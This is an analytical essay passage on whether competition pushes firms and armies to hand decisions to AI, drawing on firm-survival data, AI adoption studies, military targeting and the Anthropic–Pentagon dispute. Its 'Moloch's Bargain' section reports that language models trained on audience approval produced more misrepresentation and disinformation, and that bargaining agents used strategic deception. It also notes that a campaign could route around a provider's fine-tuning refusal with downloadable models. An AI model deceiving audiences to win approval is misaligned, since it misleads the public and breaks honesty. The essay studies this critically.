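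### How listed companies disappear

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the first year it reported sales in a financial database and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them. Half of any group of companies disappeared within about ten years, whatever their age or sector.

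The death rate of listed companies can overstate how strongly they are selected, because 45.1 per cent of the deaths were mergers or acquisitions. Bankruptcy accounted for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. If these shares applied every year, about half a per cent of listed companies would go bankrupt or into liquidation annually. The real failure rate is probably higher, because another 28 per cent of deaths had unspecified causes and a struggling company may sell itself before it runs out of money.

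A takeover can still end a cautious practice if the buyer imposes its own methods. But the buyer may have wanted the company because it was successful, so we can't tell from a high rate of takeovers which practices are losing.

The constant death rate is also slight evidence against a strong theory of selection. If some companies had lasting weaknesses that made them more likely to die, they would tend to disappear first, and older groups of companies would have lower death rates. Daepp and colleagues found roughly the same rate at every age. Sorting may still occur but be offset by something else, such as older companies adapting less well to new conditions. Companies that reach the stock market have also already passed one round of selection.

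### Imitation and death among states

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), applied a similar idea of competition to states. No world government protects them, so each must provide for its own security, and those that do it badly suffer. Waltz expected this to make rivals alike, because states copy the military innovations of the most successful power. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other main powers of continental Europe, and Japan, adopted its professional general staff system.

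Britain and the United States did not follow at the time, which Waltz attributed to their being outside the immediate area of competition. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one can always say that a state that failed to imitate faced too little pressure. It also suggests that a state protected by oceans or strong allies may be able to delegate less than its rivals.

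Waltz noted that states die much less often than firms do, but he didn't think selection among states depended on many of them dying. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) treats a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states in her count, which begins in 1816, have died, most of them violently. Before 1945 a state disappeared about once every three years on average, but violent state death has been very rare since then.

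Fazal explains much of the earlier pattern by geography. The states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, so it has a reason to invade even if it would prefer the buffer to stay independent. This is a serious problem for treating state death as selection for good practice. If a country's location strongly affects whether it survives, its death is weak evidence about how well it ran its army.

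Fazal attributes the fall after 1945 mainly to a norm against conquest that the United States supported and enforced. States had in effect limited the selection that acted on them. The norm did not end military pressure, because powerful states could still overthrow a foreign government without annexing its country. Leaders who fear being overthrown this way have a reason to copy a rival's weapons even if they don't expect their state to disappear. Fazal warned in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that the norm was in danger.

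Elimination has therefore been slow among firms and rare among modern states. This history gives little support to the claim that elimination will force everyone to delegate within a decade or two, so the argument from competition must rely on imitation and fear. Both can work quickly, as the iron ore mines show, but they depend on what managers and generals believe about their rivals.

### Whether AI would open a wider gap

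Defenders of the argument can accept this history and reply that competition will select firms more strongly in the future. The firms in all of these studies relied on people. If AI systems with the advantages that Kulveit and colleagues describe did most of a firm's work, its costs might fall to a tenth of a cautious rival's. That gap would be far larger than any produced by ordinary differences in management, and the cautious firm could not make up for it with loyal customers or low wages.

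Elimination would act quickly on its own only if the growth gap were very large. In an evenly split market without copying, heavy delegators' sales would have to grow about 25 per cent a year faster than those of cautious firms to give them a 90 per cent share within ten years, and about 55 per cent a year faster to do so within five. Gaps this large do occur when a new product replaces an old one, so the reply is reasonable for AI that can run most of a business.

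Even then, a large productivity gap may not be enough. The fivefold gaps in China and India show that producers with very different productivity can coexist for a long time when markets do little to move customers and capital towards the more productive ones. Licensing rules, public ownership or trade barriers could protect cautious firms in the same way, at some cost to consumers. A very large lead may also be harder to copy, as it seems to be for plants far behind the world leader, so a larger gap would speed up the elimination of less productive firms but slow down imitation.

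Testing the reply would require data linking how much each firm delegates to its later growth, profits and survival. Firms' returns from today's AI are a first clue, but a high return does not show that rivals without AI are shrinking. Researchers would also need to measure management quality before firms adopt AI, since well-managed firms may both adopt it earlier and grow faster for other reasons.

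A widening productivity gap would be weak evidence by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which a surge of innovation brings new firms into an industry, the productivity gap widens while they experiment, and the industry as a whole then becomes more productive. It would be stronger evidence if firms with little delegation lost market share or closed more often than similar firms, and if productivity regained its influence on growth, reversing the trend that Decker and colleagues found.

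The official productivity series end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which is too early to settle this. The manufacturing figures stop in 2021, and the retail figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) stop in 2017. For states, the best evidence would be how quickly armies copy a rival's use of AI after seeing it succeed, and whether those that hold back start to lose allies, territory or wars.

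## What firms gain and lose by handing decisions to AI

Researchers have begun to measure how using AI affects firms. Their results are easier to interpret if we separate the different losses a firm takes by being cautious with AI.

Take a lender that keeps human loan officers while its rivals let software decide. Its answers come more slowly, so some borrowers go elsewhere. It handles fewer applications, and it pays people to make or check decisions that cost its rivals very little. On the other hand, it may avoid lawsuits over unfair refusals, the loss of angry customers, and a batch of bad loans that a faulty model would have approved. The cost of caution is the difference:

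cost of caution = (slower decisions + forgone output + human checks) − (avoided liability + avoided loss of customers + avoided failures)

If the first bracket is $5 million a year and the second is $2 million, caution costs the lender $3 million a year, and competition works against caution. If the second bracket is $6 million instead, caution saves the lender $1 million a year, and it gains on its rivals.

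The gains from handing decisions to AI appear in a firm's accounts every month, while much of the loss is uncertain and may take years to appear. Managers can therefore delegate because they wrongly believe that caution would leave the firm worse off.

### Adoption and profits

In surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37 per cent. Older figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function.

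Firms that use AI do not necessarily delegate decisions to it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. About two thirds of the firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Firms that used AI more broadly did better commercially, but this is only a correlation.

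*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of all respondents who said AI had contributed to operating profit stayed at about 37 per cent. Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of profit to AI and called its impact significant. A fifth said running costs had limited their use of AI.

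These figures are respondents' impressions, not audited accounts. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which if anything makes the flat figure more believable. Even with a flat share, profits from AI could have risen, because the 37 per cent may be earning more from it than they did a year ago.

AI could also matter a great deal to competition without raising profits. If ten haulage firms use AI to cut their costs by 5 per cent and then undercut each other until prices have fallen by as much, none of them earns more than before, but an eleventh firm that kept its old methods would now be losing money. Whether caution costs a firm money depends on how it does compared with its rivals, which the McKinsey figures can't show. The figures do count against the idea that early adopters already earn so much that everyone else must follow.

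### More code, but not as much more software

Software developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The proxy for productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

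*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, with a control group of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept rising as developers gained experience, to about one and a half times its old level.

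The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

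The proxy did not measure the higher spending or the reduced human review that came with the extra output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

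People used to decide whether code was good enough, and the company has now delegated that decision to software for many changes. It did so because people could not keep up with the code, not because the target required it. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without any explicit review.

We can't yet tell whether the company will regret this. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure does not capture problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

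Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code becomes software that people use. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but produced only 30 per cent more releases.

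Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Demirer and colleagues also counted apps in four large online marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Let *x* be the code that arrives at a stage and *h* the human effort spent there, and suppose for illustration that both start at 1 and matter equally. The output *y* of the stage is then:

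*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by about 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

A rival that delegates only the coding gains little over a cautious firm. But once code is plentiful, output depends almost entirely on *h*, and a rival that could use AI to double its reviewing capacity would double its output. Firms that keep human checks therefore give up more output as AI improves at the other tasks. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to approve some changes automatically.

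### Studies of delegated decisions

In most of this research, AI assists people who still make the decisions. Few studies observe decisions that a firm has handed over to AI, and even in those a person often remains involved.

The largest study concerns hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that interviewed some applicants with an AI voice agent. According to an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more staying for at least 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse. The people hired were no less productive.

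Caution about AI-led interviews had hurt this firm without its recruiters knowing. The firm had not handed the hiring decision to AI, though, because human recruiters still judged every interview. They took about twice as long to review the AI-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which offset some of the gain.

Bargaining experiments also suggest that human checks can reduce the gains from using AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a trading game with AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. They liked the adviser best, but groups gained most in total when the AI negotiated alone. People with an adviser often ignored or scaled back the offers it suggested because they seemed too risky. The AI that negotiated alone also made players who had no AI better off, rather than exploiting them.

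Delegated pricing could harm customers if algorithms learn to collude to keep prices high. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this in a laboratory market with an algorithm capable of such collusion. Prices were lower with the algorithm than when people set them alone, so customers gained. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm.

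None of these experiments lasted long enough to show the rarer losses in the second bracket. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a trial in which the Chinese company Alibaba had an AI agent answer some customer service chats under human supervision for 17 days in August 2024. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, and Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended. A trial that short can measure how many chats each worker completes, but not whether dissatisfied customers leave over the following year.

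### "Moloch's Bargain"

Trials like these do not show whether an AI system that learns from commercial success also learns to deceive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch has become a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

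GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce whichever message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict the audience's comments. Training with text feedback minimises:

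−log π(*m*\* | *a*) − Σ log π(*tᵢ* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, *a* is the product, candidate or article, *m*\* is the preferred message with its reasoning, and *tᵢ* is what character *i* thought of messages *m*₁ and *m*₂. The sum runs over all 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term, and neither term depends on whether a message is true.

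A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50, in percentage points.

| Arena | Model | Gain | Harmful messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
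| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harm increased in most cases, although disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. Its election figures combine one model's gain with the other's harms.

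The 14 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, the share of misleading pitches was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. The social media result for Qwen is much more convincing, because disinformation nearly tripled and the figures hardly varied between runs. However, the disinformation check counted only numbers and other quantitative claims missing from the source.

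Deception probably also contributed little to the gain in sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, that would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 percentage points gained in win rate. The check may have missed subtler exaggeration, but on these figures a seller could remove the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the gain. For Qwen's election statements, however, the same calculation implies that the extra populism and disinformation could account for up to about three quarters of the gain.

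The experiment's main weakness is its simulated judges. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation and populism again increased, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), which closely matches the simulated gain. But the choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, and the significance test treated every choice as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. The participants also didn't buy anything. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. A real customer who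 discovered the mistake could return the case. They acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in ways their simulated audience could not.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether deception helps the agents that use it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), AI bargaining agents turned to strategic deception in simulated deals. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) also deceived by default, but telling them that deception was allowed did not help them win. One group of strong models won 80 per cent of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when the instructions allowed it.

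### Harm to the firm and harm to outsiders

A seller whose AI invents silicone watch cases will face returns, bad reviews and lost customers. If these cost enough, the seller will rein in the system without any law or agreement with rivals. But when a social media account inflates a death toll, most readers never find out, and the account keeps its likes.

A firm loses business through proxy drift when the drift harms people the firm needs, and those people can recognise the harm, trace it to the firm and go elsewhere. Self-driving cars meet these conditions unusually well, because a crash is public and the company responsible is generally easy to identify. Unreviewed code meets them in part, because customers will complain if it fails, though perhaps only years later. Competition can also be slow to remove firms that mainly harm themselves, as the long survival of badly managed manufacturers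 shows.

Harm to outsiders affects a firm's cost of caution only if someone makes the firm pay for that harm. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organisations responsible may answer for it only if a court finds them liable.

In the first version of the lender example, caution cost $3 million a year. Suppose that delegating would also do $10 million of harm to other people, such as applicants whom the software turns down for bad reasons. Counting everyone, delegation now does $7 million more harm than good. But caution still costs the lender $3 million, so competition still favours delegation. Fiercer competition would make this worse, although it would help correct a lender whose software was merely approving bad loans.

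If courts made lenders pay more than 30 per cent of the harm to outsiders, caution would be cheaper for them. Courts could do this only if someone detected the harm and proved where it came from, which is hard for an applicant who sees only a refusal.

AI suppliers can also impose caution on many users at once. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, it rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could get around this by training a model that anyone can download, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

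## Military rivalry and the speed of decisions

A court can make a lender pay for harm to outsiders, but armies at war rarely face a court. Armed forces are also the strongest example for the argument from competition, because speed can decide an engagement and the loser may get no second chance. A warship's crew may have only a minute or two to shoot down an incoming missile. A shop can win back customers it lost to a faster rival, but a navy can't undo the sinking of a ship, so an admiral may refuse to accept even a small risk of being slower than the enemy.

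Secrecy adds to the pressure to delegate. A drone that needs a person's approval before it fires can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing the software. Even after an attack, public information doesn't always show how much people were involved, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A government that can't check what its rival has delegated may assume the worst and delegate more itself.

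Some buyers and sellers of these systems describe the stakes in much the same way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that the military's new AI tools were meant to achieve "absolute decision superiority", according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which supplies the US military's main targeting software. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports his claim that cutting the time between detection and strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Karp has a commercial interest in making this claim, but generals who believe it have a reason to delegate decisions to AI whether or not it is true.

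### How a faster enemy shortens human review

Suppose two armies have artillery within range of each other, and whichever fires first destroys the other's guns. Army A needs 3 minutes to find the enemy guns and 4 minutes to aim and fire. Army B needs 12 minutes for everything. If both start at the same moment, Army A can fire first only if:

time for human review < enemy's total time − own time for all other steps

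Army B takes 12 minutes to fire, and Army A takes 7 minutes if it doesn't check its target. If Army A is to fire first, its officer has just under 5 minutes to check that the target is a gun and not a farmer's lorry. Army B then lets software choose its targets, which cuts its total to 9 minutes, leaving the officer just under 2. Once Army B needs only 7 minutes, Army A no longer has time to check the target and still fire first.

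Army A can regain some time by automating its search. If the search takes 1 minute instead of 3, the officer has 2 minutes again. But Army B faces the same choice, and if each side keeps responding to the other, both end up with less review and neither has a lasting lead.

An army under this pressure can keep human approval but move it earlier. An officer who used to approve each shot may instead approve a list of targets, then only the types of target and the area where software may fire, and finally only the activation of the system. By that stage, as A News explains, the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

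People also have less time to review each target when software proposes more of them, even if no enemy is about to fire. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Palantir's Maven Smart System did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If 20 people spent 24 hours only checking 1,000 targets, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, compared with 48 hours if 2,000 people did the checking.

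The artillery example depends on the slower side losing everything, but in most military decisions it wouldn't. An army that waits a day to attack a bridge will still find it there. Governments can also gain time, for instance by putting nuclear missiles in submarines that an enemy can't find. A country that can still retaliate a week later doesn't need to launch within minutes of a warning that may be false.

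### Commanders, small numbers and rare wars

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that picks the wrong target may hit friendly troops or widen a war that the government wanted to limit. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't ban them but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rigorous testing before deployment. A commander's wish for control is a good safeguard against a system that disobeys, but a much weaker one against a system that does exactly what it was told when it was given the wrong objective.

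Few states can build the most advanced military AI, so a useful agreement would need fewer parties than one among thousands of firms. Armies also get little feedback. A retailer sees its sales every week, while an army may go decades without fighting an equal. Modern states rarely disappear when they fight badly, so selection by defeat is slow. With so little feedback, an army can also delegate decisions badly for years without finding out.

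Ukraine has had much more frequent feedback. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for the front and who has repeatedly had to decide how much AI to use. He says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. For that task, caution seems to have helped more than it hurt. But this is one manufacturer's experience, and better image recognition could make caution a disadvantage.

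### Body counts in Vietnam

Armies that can't tell whether they are winning need a proxy. In Vietnam, the United States had no moving front line to show its progress. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The number of enemy dead, or body count, became a leading measure of success and affected officers' careers.

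Units exaggerated their counts of enemy dead and included civilians. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. The army promoted the division's commander, Julian Ewell, and its inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians.

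Even an accurate body count would have been misleading, because the communist forces could often limit their losses by choosing when to fight, and they were willing to bear far more deaths than American planners expected. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that only 2 per cent thought the body count was a valid measure of progress, while about 60 per cent said that units often inflated it.

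Kinnard asked them after American troops had left, so we can't be sure how many held this view during the war. But if even half of them did, the army kept using a measure that many of its own leaders distrusted. Fighting an enemy that was winning the war did not make the army abandon the measure in time.

### Targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system that combines satellite images, drone video and other data, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to rank the targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

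The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses AI systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

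As with the body count, a number that was easy to raise stood in for winning, but the evidence here is thinner. Feldstein is an outside observer, nobody has shown that officers' careers depended on the number of strikes, and we don't know whether a slower campaign would have achieved more. According to O'Connor, former officials say the software largely worked as intended. That is compatible with proxy drift, which doesn't require a malfunction.

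One strike on the first day shows what may be lost when review is short. An American-made Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials say that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and it had its own website. Military Times cites reports that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people rather than AI for this.

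So on present evidence, Minab is not a case of AI choosing badly. But it does raise the question of whether anyone verified the target, which members of Congress have asked the Pentagon. Someone with internet access could probably have found the school in half an hour. The building was a fixed target, so the artillery calculation gives no reason to hurry, although a delay might have made the strike less of a surprise.

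Central Command, which has not officially accepted responsibility, has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well prevent another Minab. But software now does more of the checking as well as proposing targets, which resembles the successive fixes in Christiano's 2021 story.

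### Restraint between governments

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. Both sides gave up very little by making it, since neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It does not cover the harder cases. If software warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response within six minutes, the president still makes the decision, but the software may in effect have determined it.

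The US and Chinese governments have both kept much of their freedom to use AI in conventional weapons. The Pentagon says it is becoming an "AI-first fighting force", as Noury reports in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026). China proposed in 2022 to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only lethal systems that few generals would want, since they must, among other things, be impossible to switch off and kill indiscriminately. Chinese military doctrine also treats AI as central to future war.

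The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

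The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. This fits the prediction that serious military rivals will not accept limits, but it doesn't show that they would break a limit they had accepted. They may also prefer having these weapons to nobody having them, in which case the deadlock would be a conflict of interests rather than a coordination failure among them.

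### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, so a supplier can also try to set limits. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks.

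The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon held that a company should not restrict lawful military uses of software the armed forces depend on.

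On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which permits "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

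On paper, this is less restrictive than what Anthropic wanted, because it prohibits only what existing rules already prohibit. OpenAI disagrees, saying its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Its models run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves, OpenAI controls the safety software, and the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. Outsiders can't check how well these safeguards work. Neither company's limits would stop a model from ranking targets for people to approve, as Claude did in Maven.

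Google and xAI had already gone further, accepting the "all lawful use" clause for an unclassified military platform and removing some restrictions from their models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. A person familiar with OpenAI's deliberations told Albergotti that some employees wanted to take part because they anticipated that xAI's model, Grok, might otherwise gain an advantage.

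By September, Michael was saying that about 90 per cent of classified use had left Anthropic, and that Maven had switched months earlier and now used ChatGPT and Grok. He also claimed that Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, Pentagon staff had told Reuters in the spring that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better. If the staff were right, Anthropic lost the work because of its terms rather than the quality of its product.

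The courts have since split over the designation. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the military considered necessary. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

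Ordinary competition explains only part of this. A customer that merely prefers a more permissive supplier switches to one, but the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Still, it could do so because rivals were ready to replace Anthropic. Had all the leading suppliers insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or force a company to comply. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, so even suppliers acting together might not have been able to keep the exceptions.

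## When rivals can keep an agreement to hold back

Game theorists have long known that, under certain conditions, rivals can keep a promise to hold back without a court to enforce it. The usual reason for believing the third premise, that rivals cannot hold a joint limit on delegation, is the temptation to cheat. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all promised to refuse the Pentagon fully autonomous weapons, any one of them could have taken the whole contract by quietly breaking its promise. How demanding the conditions for keeping such a promise are depends on what each rival would do if it were sure the others were holding back.

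### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two firms each choose either to hold back by leaving certain decisions to people or to race by delegating those decisions to AI. The table shows what a firm earns in one round.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so in a single round both race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

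If the firms meet every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does and race forever after the first breach. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the firm is impatient or if the game may end soon. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if:

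δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Most firms should meet this condition easily. One that values next year's profit 10 per cent less than this year's has a δ of 0.9. Even then, restraint is possible but not certain, because if each firm expects the other to race, both will.

The condition is harder to meet when cheating is hard to detect. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the cheater earns 5 in each of them before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. With a lag of twelve rounds, δ must be at least about 0.94, and the firm with a δ of 0.9 would cheat.

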